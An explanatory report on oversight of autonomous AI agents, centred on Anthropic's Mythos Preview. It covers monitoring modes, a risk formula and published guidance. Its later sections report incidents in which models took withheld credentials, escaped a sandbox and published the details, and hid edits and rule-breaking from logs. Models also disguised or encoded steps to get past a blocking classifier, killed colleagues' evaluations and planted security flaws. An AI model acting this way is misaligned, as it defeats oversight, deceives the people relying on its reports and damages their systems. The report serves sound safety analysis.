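# Running highly capable AI agents without monitoring: when oversight is needed and how developers justify the remaining risk

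## What it means to run an AI agent without monitoring

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. This ability helps software defenders, but it would also speed up attacks if anyone could use it. Anthropic therefore offered the model to selected organisations, for defensive security work only, through Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

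Anthropic urged these organisations to remain cautious about running the model unmonitored in settings where it could cause significant harm. It called the model its best-aligned to date, meaning the least inclined to act against what its developer or user intends. But it wrote in the same document that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong, and because people give such a model harder work and watch it less.

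An organisation that wants to follow the advice has to decide what counts as monitoring, and that depends on how an agent works.

### One task, from instruction to result

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model itself only produces text, including requests to use a tool, which are known as tool calls. A program around the model, called a scaffold or harness, lists the available tools, runs the tool calls and returns their output to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which may take minutes or days. The agent's permissions determine which systems and data its tool calls can reach and which actions they can take.

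Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checks on Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a page that shows the wrong dates. The agent first searches the project and reads files. In automatic mode, these actions run without a check because reading changes nothing. The agent then rewrites a few lines in one of the project's files. This edit also runs unchecked, because the version-control system keeps the old text and the programmer can compare the two versions.

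Next the agent needs a shell command to run the project's tests. A shell command can do almost anything the programmer's own account can do, so the call first goes to a classifier, here a second AI model that decides whether the command may run. The classifier receives the programmer's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes those so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

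If the tests fail because a database rejects the agent's login, the agent may search the configuration files for another password that works, rather than stop and ask as a careful colleague would. Anthropic lists this among the actions that the classifier should block. When the classifier blocks it, the agent receives a refusal instead of the tool's output, with instructions to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and a person has to decide what to do next.

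Once the tests pass, the agent proposes its change to the shared code, and a colleague can read the proposal before accepting it. This review is useful, but it covers only the code change, which shows a corrected date format. The search for a password left no trace in the code, so only someone who looks at the tool calls, either live or in a log, will find out about it.

### Degrees of oversight

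In principle, the strictest arrangement is approval of each action, in which the agent waits for a person before every command or file change. Claude Code long worked this way by default. The weakness is that people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they do object when a question seems worth their attention.

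Automatic blocking takes the person out of routine decisions. A classifier can judge each action before it takes effect, as in the example above. A sandbox instead confines all the agent's actions to a closed computing environment, away from other systems. Sandboxes take work to maintain because someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs network access weakens the isolation. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that a business runs on).

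Live monitoring follows the session as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. One of the company's agents split a login token into two pieces so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews everything the agent has done in the session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who takes a closer look and decides whether it should continue. Because the monitor judges a pattern of actions instead of a single command, some of those actions may already have taken effect by the time it pauses the work.

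After-the-fact monitoring, which developers call offline or asynchronous monitoring, means reviewing records of what an agent has already done, so it cannot stop those actions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a system in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads records of the company's internal sessions and flags suspicious ones. Further filters discard most of the false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 sessions a week. The company can use their findings to reverse the damage where it can, look for similar cases and change how it trains the next model.

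In the extreme case, an agent runs with no oversight at all, and this is not rare. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission request, and Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions started with it on. Some of those programmers were no doubt watching their screens, but the agent did not have to wait for their approval. Others had gradually reached nearly the same arrangement. About half of the active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain shell commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

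Developers combine these arrangements. Anthropic uses a sandbox or a blocking classifier for its most autonomous internal agents, and also monitors them after the fact. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a sequence of activation probes (small detectors attached to the model's internal signals), an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, and finally a human response.

### What "unmonitored" can mean

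In the simplest case, an agent leaves no record of what it does. This may be because nobody set up logging on the machine or because the agent's permissions let it turn logging off. Anthropic's blocking rules for Claude Code cover attempts to disable logging, since an agent that succeeds also prevents any later review.

More often a record exists and nobody reads it. In April 2026 Anthropic kept logs of most of its evaluations, the tests of what a model can and will do, but its system for monitoring them after the fact did not cover most of them. This gap mattered because Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during such tests, as the company disclosed in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that, apart from some high-risk tests, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling also limited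 the monitoring of everyday internal work. The more thorough of Anthropic's two monitors, which read the instructions to the agent as well as its output, covered a quarter of the tool-using steps in the most common agent programs. Because a session has many steps, this sample still captured most of the instructions given in those programs. The monitor covered only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use.

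A person may also read the record too late. An agent can delete a database in seconds. A reviewer who finds the command the next morning can restore the data if there is a backup, but otherwise can only explain the loss. Anthropic accepts this limit, crediting after-the-fact monitoring with significant protection against threats from which it can recover. Logs offer very little protection against hard-to-reverse harm, meaning damage that can be undone only with great effort or expense, if at all. A company can therefore keep complete records and read them all, but still be running its agent unmonitored in the sense that matters most for a live system, because nobody checks the agent's actions in time to stop them.

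### Who can see what the agent does

What it means to run an agent without monitoring depends on the setting. Developers use a model before anyone else does, and often more freely. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, after a small group conducted a 24-hour review of its behaviour. Staff then used it for coding, research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. In this setting, the developer owns the model, the computers and the logs, and its monitors can read the model's written reasoning. Outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish or is required to publish.

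Some models stay in internal use. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers a model intended only for internal use and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Internal models can also be less finished than the ones customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that a model in development may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training.

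Under restricted external access, the developer gives the model to vetted organisations, which run the agent on their own code and systems. Their staff can see what the agent does, while the developer sees less and looks for different things. For Glasswing partners, Anthropic runs classifiers that detect three kinds of cyber misuse: activity with almost no innocent purpose, such as building computer worms; riskier work that defenders sometimes need, such as writing exploits; and common work with some potential for harm, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose not to block anything based on these alerts, so that defenders could do their work.

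None of these categories covers an agent that deletes the wrong files. Anthropic's after-the-fact system, which might detect this, covers the company's own users. Anthropic often learns of strange behaviour elsewhere through emails, social media posts and the feedback button in its apps. In practice, the partner is probably the only party able to catch a damaging action in time, which is a good reason to address the monitoring advice to partners.

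General release makes the model available to anyone who signs up, including many users who have no security team. Developers compensate with stronger blocking. In June, Anthropic (2026) released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Partners can use the other form, Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards. Users of a general release can inspect what an agent did on their own machines. The developer's classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, but its staff see only part of what else the agent does. When Anthropic studied harmful actions in real Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026, it used only data from accounts whose owners had agreed to this.

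### Harm without a malicious user

Early coverage of Mythos Preview was mostly about misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. Fortune (2026), for example, reported Anthropic's concern that the model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Three weeks later, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers were looking at the wrong problem, or at least only half of it. They asked what a highly capable model does when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced constraints. This section is about that situation, in which an agent causes harm while working on an ordinary task for a user who means no harm.

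Anthropic's engineers give four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, understanding the goal but going further than the user would allow, as in the search for a spare password. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared database as a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page or file to divert the agent from its task, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though the engineers said they did not currently see this in practice. Prompt injection does not fit neatly under misuse or accident, because someone malicious is involved but that person is not the user.

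Anyone reading a developer's estimate of risk needs to know which causes of harm it covers, even though the cause hardly matters to someone who has to stop the action. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes but covers reckless actions, in which the model ignores an obvious or stated safety limit to finish its task. If an agent wiped a customer's records through a simple misunderstanding, it would be a disaster for the customer but would not count towards the risk that Anthropic calculated.

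### System cards and risk reports

Most of the public evidence on these matters comes from system cards and risk reports. A system card describes one model's capabilities and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic publishes one with every major release, and the card for Mythos Preview was its first for a model that it did not make generally available. A risk report covers all of the company's models together. It presents an argument about what they can do, how that could lead to catastrophe, which safeguards guard against it, and how much risk remains with those safeguards in place, which is called the residual risk.

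Developers publish risk reports less often than they release models. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an additional discussion whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, and for Mythos Preview this was the *Alignment Risk Update*. In it, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that by August the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The developer writes both the risk reports and the additional discussions about its own product and decides what to leave out. Anthropic removed passages from the April update that it considered commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, including details of known weaknesses in its monitoring, and promised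 the full text to an internal review team and some outside reviewers.

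## When an agent needs oversight: error rate, possible damage and what can be undone

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model but probably also its riskiest. Both can be true because alignment is about how the model tends to behave on a given task, while risk also depends on the tasks, permissions and supervision that people give it.

### The mountain-guide argument

To explain this, Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to the most remote and dangerous places.

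The company gave three reasons why the same applies to its model. A more capable model does more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misreading of a request, especially if it is as good at breaking into computers as Mythos Preview. It also tends to choose methods that the average user finds less intuitive, so users learn less from a casual look at its work. Finally, users have an incentive to supervise it less because it can work productively with more autonomy and more powerful tools.

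On the same easy climb, the experienced guide is the safer choice, and Anthropic's test results fit this analogy. In tests that isolate how a model makes decisions, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. Someone who gives the new model the old model's tasks, with the same permissions and supervision, should therefore be safer than before, and the extra danger comes from using the new model for more.

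Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A guide shares the clients' danger and so has a strong reason to turn back in bad weather, whereas an agent loses nothing if it deletes a customer's database. Climbers also know roughly which routes are dangerous, but an agent can make an ordinary task dangerous by its choice of method, for example by working around a restriction that blocks it. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview better at this than its predecessors, so some of the danger comes from the model rather than the difficulty of the task. An experienced guide also has a record of many seasons, while Anthropic had used the model internally for only six weeks when it announced it.

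The analogy also leaves open how large the effect is. Harder work can outweigh better behaviour, but whether it does depends on the amounts.

### A simple model of expected loss

A short formula makes the amounts explicit:

Expected loss = N × p × S × (1 − b) × (1 − r × d)

Here N is the number of tasks, p is the rate of harmful actions per task, and S is the damage each harmful action does if nobody stops the action or undoes the damage. The last two factors describe the safeguards. A check blocks a share b of the harmful actions before they take effect. For the rest, d is the chance that someone catches the action in time, and r is the share of the damage they can then undo.

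Developers reason in a similar way. In April, Anthropic separately assessed the risk that the model would attempt a harmful action and that the attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards. According to Zvi, the August risk report multiplies the probability of a type of misalignment by the expected harm if it occurs and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Those assessments concern catastrophic harm from misalignment, while the formula above can also cover smaller losses and honest mistakes. The formula also separates blocking an action from repairing the damage later, because permanent damage can't be repaired.

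The models and numbers in this example are hypothetical. Model A does 1,000 tasks, takes a harmful action in one of every 1,000, and does one unit of damage each time. Model B takes harmful actions a fifth as often. Because it is more reliable, people give it more tasks, 10,000 in total, and more important ones, so each harmful action does five units of damage.

| Case | Calculation | Expected loss |
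|---|---|---|
| Model A, no safeguards | 1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1 | 1 |
| Model B, no safeguards | 10,000 × 1/5,000 × 5 | 10 |
| Model B, after-the-fact monitoring, mostly reversible damage (r = 0.8, d = 0.9) | 10 × (1 − 0.72) | 2.8 |
| Model B, after-the-fact monitoring, irreversible damage (r = 0, d = 0.9) | 10 × (1 − 0) | 10 |
| Model B, irreversible damage, 80% of harmful actions blocked (b = 0.8) | 10 × (1 − 0.8) | 2 |

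Model B causes ten times the loss of Model A. It does ten times the work, and each failure does five times the damage, so to match Model A's loss through better behaviour alone, its developer would have to cut its error rate to a fiftieth of Model A's.

Per task, however, the two models are equally risky, because Model B errs a fifth as often but each error does five times the damage. The expected damage is 0.001 per task with either model, so the total rises only because Model B does more tasks. A user who switches to Model B and gives it the same number of tasks is no worse off, even though the tasks are more important. If a company gives it ten times as many tasks, the expected damage is ten times as high, but presumably the company also gets at least ten times the benefit, which the formula leaves out.

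This comparison favors Model B because it assumes users supervise both models equally. If users instead watch Model A and stop half of its harmful actions, but trust Model B and leave it alone, Model A's loss falls to 0.5 while Model B's stays at 10, which is 20 times as high. The lax supervision Anthropic describes therefore widens the gap between the models. Unfamiliar methods have a similar effect because people are less likely to stop an action they do not understand, or to notice later that it was wrong.

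After-the-fact monitoring can reduce the loss only to the extent that the damage can be undone, however good the reviewer. With r = 0.8, a reviewer who catches every harmful action in time still leaves a loss of 2, the same as the 80% block without any repair. With r = 0, the reviewer's quality makes no difference to the loss. A good reviewer may still prevent the next harmful action, for example by narrowing the agent's permissions, but the formula does not include that benefit.

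### Where the formula breaks down

The formula uses a constant p, although an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its situation. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview and its earlier versions most often tried to get around restrictions when they lacked the access a task required, or when a bug or outage blocked them. An average over all tasks would understate how often this happens in those situations.

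Using averages can greatly understate the expected loss. Suppose that in 9,900 of Model B's 10,000 tasks the agent meets no obstacle and does no harm. In the other 100 it meets an obstacle and does harm once in every 50 tasks. The average rate is still 1 in 5,000. Suppose also that a harmful action would do 50 units of damage in those 100 tasks and about 4.5 in the others, so that the average damage is still 5. The expected loss is then 100 × 1/50 × 50 = 100, ten times the figure calculated from the averages. This is a realistic concern because organisations tend to put their tightest restrictions around their most important systems, and those restrictions are the obstacles an agent meets. It is therefore better to apply the formula separately to each kind of task.

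Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose that Model B works under both an 80% block and a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions, with r = 0.8. Multiplying gives a loss of 10 × 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.56, but this is right only if the reviewer also catches 90% of the actions that get past the block. If both checks are AI models that read the same records, the same disguised actions may well fool both. In the worst case that fits these figures, the block has also missed every action that the reviewer misses. The reviewer then catches only half of what gets past the block, and the loss is 1.2, more than double the first estimate.

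A fault in one safeguard can change the agent's behaviour. Anthropic reported that when the blocking classifier had an outage, the model sometimes tried, unsuccessfully, to get its commands through by encoding them.

Zvi raises a related objection to the August risk report. If a model were broadly misaligned without anyone knowing, safeguards that rely on detection would probably not have prevented the harm. He accepts that the report's multiplication is true by definition, but he does not know how anyone would measure the quantities. The simple formula has the same problem, because few organisations know p or d for their agents. Even a developer's estimate can change without a new measurement of either. Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents. The formula is more useful for working out which factor a safeguard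 changes than for producing a number for a budget.

Judging risk by average loss makes a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million count the same as the certain loss of one. A hospital or bank that could not survive the larger loss has good reason to spend more on preventing it than the average would justify.

### Four conditions that call for oversight

Even without reliable numbers, the formula helps identify when an agent needs close oversight. One such case is when it has broad permissions, because what an agent can access limits how large S can be. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limit has to be technical. It does not count an instruction such as "do not delete files" as a security control, because the model may not follow it. An agent that summarises someone's email should have a connection that lets it read messages but not send or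 delete them.

Narrow permissions are often impractical for an agent that does a skilled employee's work. Within Anthropic, Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, but it could perform most of the actions considered in the company's risk assessment. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out any of the harmful scenarios based on limited permissions alone.

Irreversible effects are another condition, since they bring r close to zero. Whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself and on preparation, such as backups. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes but cannot take back a leaked customer list. Some actions become permanent over time, for example when a system overwrites its old backups or other people start to rely on a wrong figure.

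Long unattended runs reduce d, because a person who checks once a day cannot catch damage that becomes permanent within an hour. They also give the agent more opportunities to meet an obstacle, and its later steps may build on an early mistake, so that undoing the mistake means discarding a day's work. Users also cannot assume that an agent will correct itself. Anthropic reports that when outside testers gave Mythos Preview a record in which it had already sabotaged its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

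When users cannot easily check an agent's work, they are less able to stop mistakes beforehand or find them afterward. A person who cannot follow a 2,000-line change to an encryption library will not reliably stop a bad version, and will not find the flaw the next day either. A test that fails visibly helps, but only with the faults its author thought of.

The factors multiply, so their combination matters more than any one of them. A research assistant with read-only access to public documents needs little supervision, even if it runs all night. The Spanish data protection authority uses a similar rule, described by Nannini and colleagues, that an agent without human oversight should not combine input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data, and the power to take actions that affect people. The rule grew out of work on prompt injection, where an attacker needs that combination to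 steal data through the agent. It would not protect against an agent that misunderstands its task.

### Three tasks compared

Editing a code branch is the easiest case. A branch is a separate copy of a project's code, and changes to it affect nobody else until someone merges them into the main version. The old text survives, so r is close to 1, and a colleague usually reads the changes before the merge. Review after the edit is enough here, provided the agent is confined to the branch. If it can also run shell commands with network access and a programmer's passwords, S covers everything those passwords give access to, and the commands need a separate check. The merge also deserves attention, because once the company ships the code to customers, it can withdraw a faulty version but cannot undo the harm the fault has already done.

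Changing a production database is harder to judge. Suppose an agent merging duplicate customer records also merges some that belong to different people. Restoring the previous night's backup would recover the old records but erase the day's orders. By the time anyone notices, another system may have sent invoices to the wrong addresses. So r starts fairly high and falls by the hour. It makes sense to give the agent read-only access by default, let it test the change on a copy, and have a person approve the final command. That person will decide better if the request shows how many records will change. Even someone who cannot read the query can see that merging 40,000 records is wrong for a company with 50,000 customers.

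Sending messages to outsiders has the lowest r. Once someone has read an email, the company can apologise but cannot take it back, and one faulty template can reach thousands of people. After-the-fact monitoring is nearly useless for messages already sent. Instead, the agent can write drafts for a person to send, or a program can hold each message for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it. An agent that also reads incoming mail and has access to customer files meets all the conditions in the Spanish rule. Actions that don't look like messages can also reach outsiders. Anthropic found very rare cases in which Mythos Preview shared confidential material with a colleague by putting it on a web page that people outside the company could also open.

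### What published guidance recommends

In a report on managing agent risks that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They recommend human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. They cite the Singapore government's framework, which calls for human approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

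Some products already include such checks. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back to a person, who may change the details before the action goes ahead. Both developers supply the means to pause the agent. The companion report leaves the organisation that runs the agent to choose the combination of checks that suits its work.

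The same report also favours graduated autonomy, in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. This is sensible for the code branch, but it is close to the habit Anthropic warned about, where people stop checking an agent because it has behaved well. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that does harm once in 1,000 tasks on average has a better than one-in-three chance of completing 1,000 tasks in a row without incident. And if those tasks were all edits to a branch, they are little evidence of what the agent will do with a production database. As the record grows, an organisation could relax the checks on reversible work but keep them on irreversible work.

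Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems allow effective human oversight. Some agents take irreversible actions, such as emailing third parties, carrying out financial transactions, changing production databases or deploying code to live systems. Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough if the provider's risk assessment finds that the permanent outcome would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs ways for people to step in while it is working. Nannini and colleagues suggest confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the organisation using the agent can adjust.

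This rule applies only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes tools for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The paper does not put ordinary coding agents in that category. Irreversibility alone does not trigger the requirement. For example, an agent that permanently wiped a small retailer's stock records might ruin the business without endangering anyone's health, safety or rights. The conclusion is the paper's own reading of the Act, and by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

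Anthropic's advice to its partners was stricter in one respect. It urged caution about running Mythos Preview unmonitored, and it also urged them not to deploy the model at all in settings where its reckless actions could lead to hard-to-reverse harm. Anthropic said that the automatic mode in Claude Code appeared to reduce the risk substantially, but it did not expect the mode to eliminate it. The advice against deployment follows from the formula, because when r is zero, the loss depends on the harmful actions that aren't blocked, and if S is large enough, even a small remaining risk is too much.

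### Anthropic's 24-hour review

All of this requires a rough estimate of how often the agent does harm. For a new model, a developer has to make that estimate before it knows how people will use the model. Anthropic used to let its staff start using a new version as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready, and early versions could then run in coding tools with considerable freedom. Because Mythos Preview was so much more capable, the company added a step before internal use to prevent a misaligned model from acting against the company from inside its own systems.

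For 24 hours Anthropic kept the model out of its internal agent tools and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit, in which another AI model put it through simulated situations, and a second version of the audit that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested;
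- tests of whether it could evade safeguards, or would hide dangerous abilities by performing badly on purpose;
- measurements of how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down;
- a replay of a week of real instructions that staff had given to coding agents, with after-the-fact monitoring of the results;
- a review of its recent behaviour in training;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

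The team found no evidence that the model was pursuing hidden goals of its own. It refused to steal the weights or the keys even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But there were also warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It was also better at reasoning without writing out its steps, which made hidden planning more plausible. It sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team recommended going ahead, and the research leadership lifted the restriction after reviewing the findings.

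The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic concluded that it had not tested the model hard enough on long-running tasks. The AI auditor struggled to fake very long sessions convincingly. The purpose of the review was to limit access to a small group, but this also limited the variety of situations the model encountered. The testers had only a day, so they concentrated on blatant failures.

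Testing can also miss rare harm. If a model does harm once in 5,000 tasks, like Model B, testers need about 15,000 realistic runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 runs, they would miss it about four times out of five. A short review can therefore rule out a model that misbehaves often, but it cannot show that a model is safe to leave alone with a production database. Anthropic described its review as a coarse check on the most acute risks. It still thought the review was worthwhile and planned to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

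Anthropic admitted in a post that some of its tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By the end of August, it had added a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It had also extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, and begun building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It did not say in the post whether it had lengthened or redesigned the 24-hour review.

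Anthropic now advises outside testers to check the test environment before a cybersecurity test begins, by having the model itself try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision and without internet access. Anthropic said that it follows the same practices internally. For an organisation that runs agents on its own systems, this check may be more useful than testing the model beforehand, because inspecting its sandbox is far easier than estimating how often a new model misbehaves.

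### What oversight costs

Requiring human approval slows an agent down. Suppose an agent takes 120 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Approving them all would take the full hour, so the person may save no time by using the agent. If only three of the actions are hard to reverse, approving just those would take 90 seconds.

Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests, is less visible and arguably worse, because it lowers b while the organisation still believes it has a safeguard. If extra requests cut the share of harmful actions that a person stops from 90% to 50%, five times as many get through. Bengio and colleagues note that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, responding to a US government consultation, both called approval fatigue a core weakness, while Microsoft argued for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions. Google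 DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to exploit this by flooding people with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

Some of the evidence on users is encouraging. Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for when it is needed. But specialists also get tired of alarms, or at least learn to distrust them. Anthropic found that its reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the company kept using those tasks longer than it should have.

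Oversight can also become a formality that mainly settles who takes the blame. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Nannini and colleagues also worry that organisations will cut back on oversight if it delays work, so they propose that the agent continue with everything that does not depend on the decision while a person considers an action. For example, an agent preparing a software release could keep writing the documentation while someone checks the database change. This requires a program that tracks which steps depend on which and rechecks the waiting steps once the person has decided.

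Developers also have to compare the delay with the delay that follows an accident. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks while it built the missing safeguards.

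## Reckless actions by capable agents: what was observed and how often

In the six weeks after the 24-hour review, while its staff used Mythos Preview in their daily work, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents that the review had missed. Most were reckless actions, and in rare cases the model then hid what it had done.

Nearly all of these incidents, including all of the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. Staff tested those versions extensively, and some outside pilot users also had access to them. Anthropic adjusted the training several times with these behaviours in mind and believes the final version is greatly improved.

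### What the model did

In some incidents, the model made internal material public. A staff member wanted some technical material prepared, and the model posted it on a public web page against that person's intent. In another case, during a behavioural test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. But the model also posted details of its escape on several hard-to-find but public websites without being asked. The sandbox was separate from the computers that hold the model's weights, and the model did not show that it could reach those or any other internal system.

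In another incident, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation that no longer produced useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model shut down all similar evaluations, including every other user's, which disrupted colleagues' work.

In several cases the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and for the company's source code. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model rightly reported that it lacked the credentials to sign the change. The user replied, "But you did it before!" This prompted the model to search more and more widely for credentials and finally to try to extract them from the program that was supervising it, although the user had not authorised any of this.

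The concealed violations are the most worrying for anyone who relies on logs. In one session, the model had been told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It accidentally saw the answer through an overly broad search, then submitted it without disclosing the source and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspiciously exact. In another session, it edited files without permission and made sure the edits would not appear in the project's change history. In a third, the classifier in Claude Code blocked a step, and the model agreed that the block was appropriate but tried to disguise the same step, which the classifier also caught.

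When asked to look for security flaws in a program, earlier versions also occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as if they had already been there. Anthropic saw this only inside a sandbox and never in real software, but it matters to Glasswing partners, who use the model to find security flaws.

Anthropic has not seen the final version misbehave this severely or try to deceive anyone in this way. It still takes reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings, and the clearest theme in staff feedback was that it kept trying when it should have stopped and waited for a person. Outside partners in a small pilot reported no serious incidents. This is encouraging, but the final version was in use for only part of the six weeks, so it had fewer chances to go wrong.

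### Rates and their denominators

Anthropic published several rates, each of which counts something different.

| Behaviour | Reported frequency | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Significant incidents | A few dozen | All internal use (no total given) |
| Breaking a rule and trying to conceal it, earlier versions | Under 0.001% | Interactions in internal testing |
| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million | Claude Code transcripts |
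| Attempts to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% | Completions in monitored internal use |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour, earlier versions | Under 0.0002% | Completions in monitored internal use |
| Getting around network restrictions | About 0.05% attempted, 0.01% succeeded | Training episodes |
| Gaining extra access when blocked | About 0.2% | Training episodes |

A completion is a single response from the model, while a transcript records a whole session and may contain hundreds of completions. If a typical session has 200 completions and the model tries to get around a restriction in 0.01% of them, this could happen in as many as 2% of sessions. Someone who mistakes 0.01% for the share of sessions could underestimate that share by a factor of 200.

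The two figures for concealment, one in 100,000 and one in a million, are consistent because both are upper limits and they count different things. The higher figure covers interactions in which the model appeared to recognise that an action was forbidden and then tried to hide it. The lower one covers only clear cases that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring found in Claude Code transcripts. Neither includes cover-ups that nobody noticed. Anthropic also warned that the rate might be higher in settings where the possibility of a cover-up is more obvious to the model.

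Even low rates can produce many events. Suppose a company's agents generate 500,000 completions a day, in 2,500 sessions. At the upper limits in the table, it would see 50 attempts a day to get around restrictions, but only one clear cover-up every 400 days. Most of the 50 would probably do little harm, because the attempts that Anthropic detected were often ineffective and never subtle. Someone would still have to deal with the ones that worked. If the "few dozen" significant incidents that Anthropic counted were about 30, it had roughly one per working day.

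Rates are far higher in some settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the later model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (about one in five) of a British government security test, in which it had internet access and no cyber safeguards. For organisations that use a model for security work, this figure is more relevant than an average over office programming, although few would give an agent so much freedom.

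### Two tests of destructive actions

After the incidents, Anthropic built two tests to measure how readily the model does damage while pursuing a user's goal.

One evaluation simulates a live production system. The model is partway through a task, and the user asks it to finish. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and there is no human to ask. Another AI model makes up the results of every tool call, so nothing real can break. The model fails if it takes a destructive action, such as disrupting other users or services. It also fails if it gives up without looking properly for a safe solution, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing to do anything.

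Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%. It did better on both measures than Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of itself. The 0.3% is not comparable to the rates from internal use, because every case in this test is designed to provoke a destructive action. A rate of about one in 330 is good under those conditions, but still too high for work on a database with no backup.

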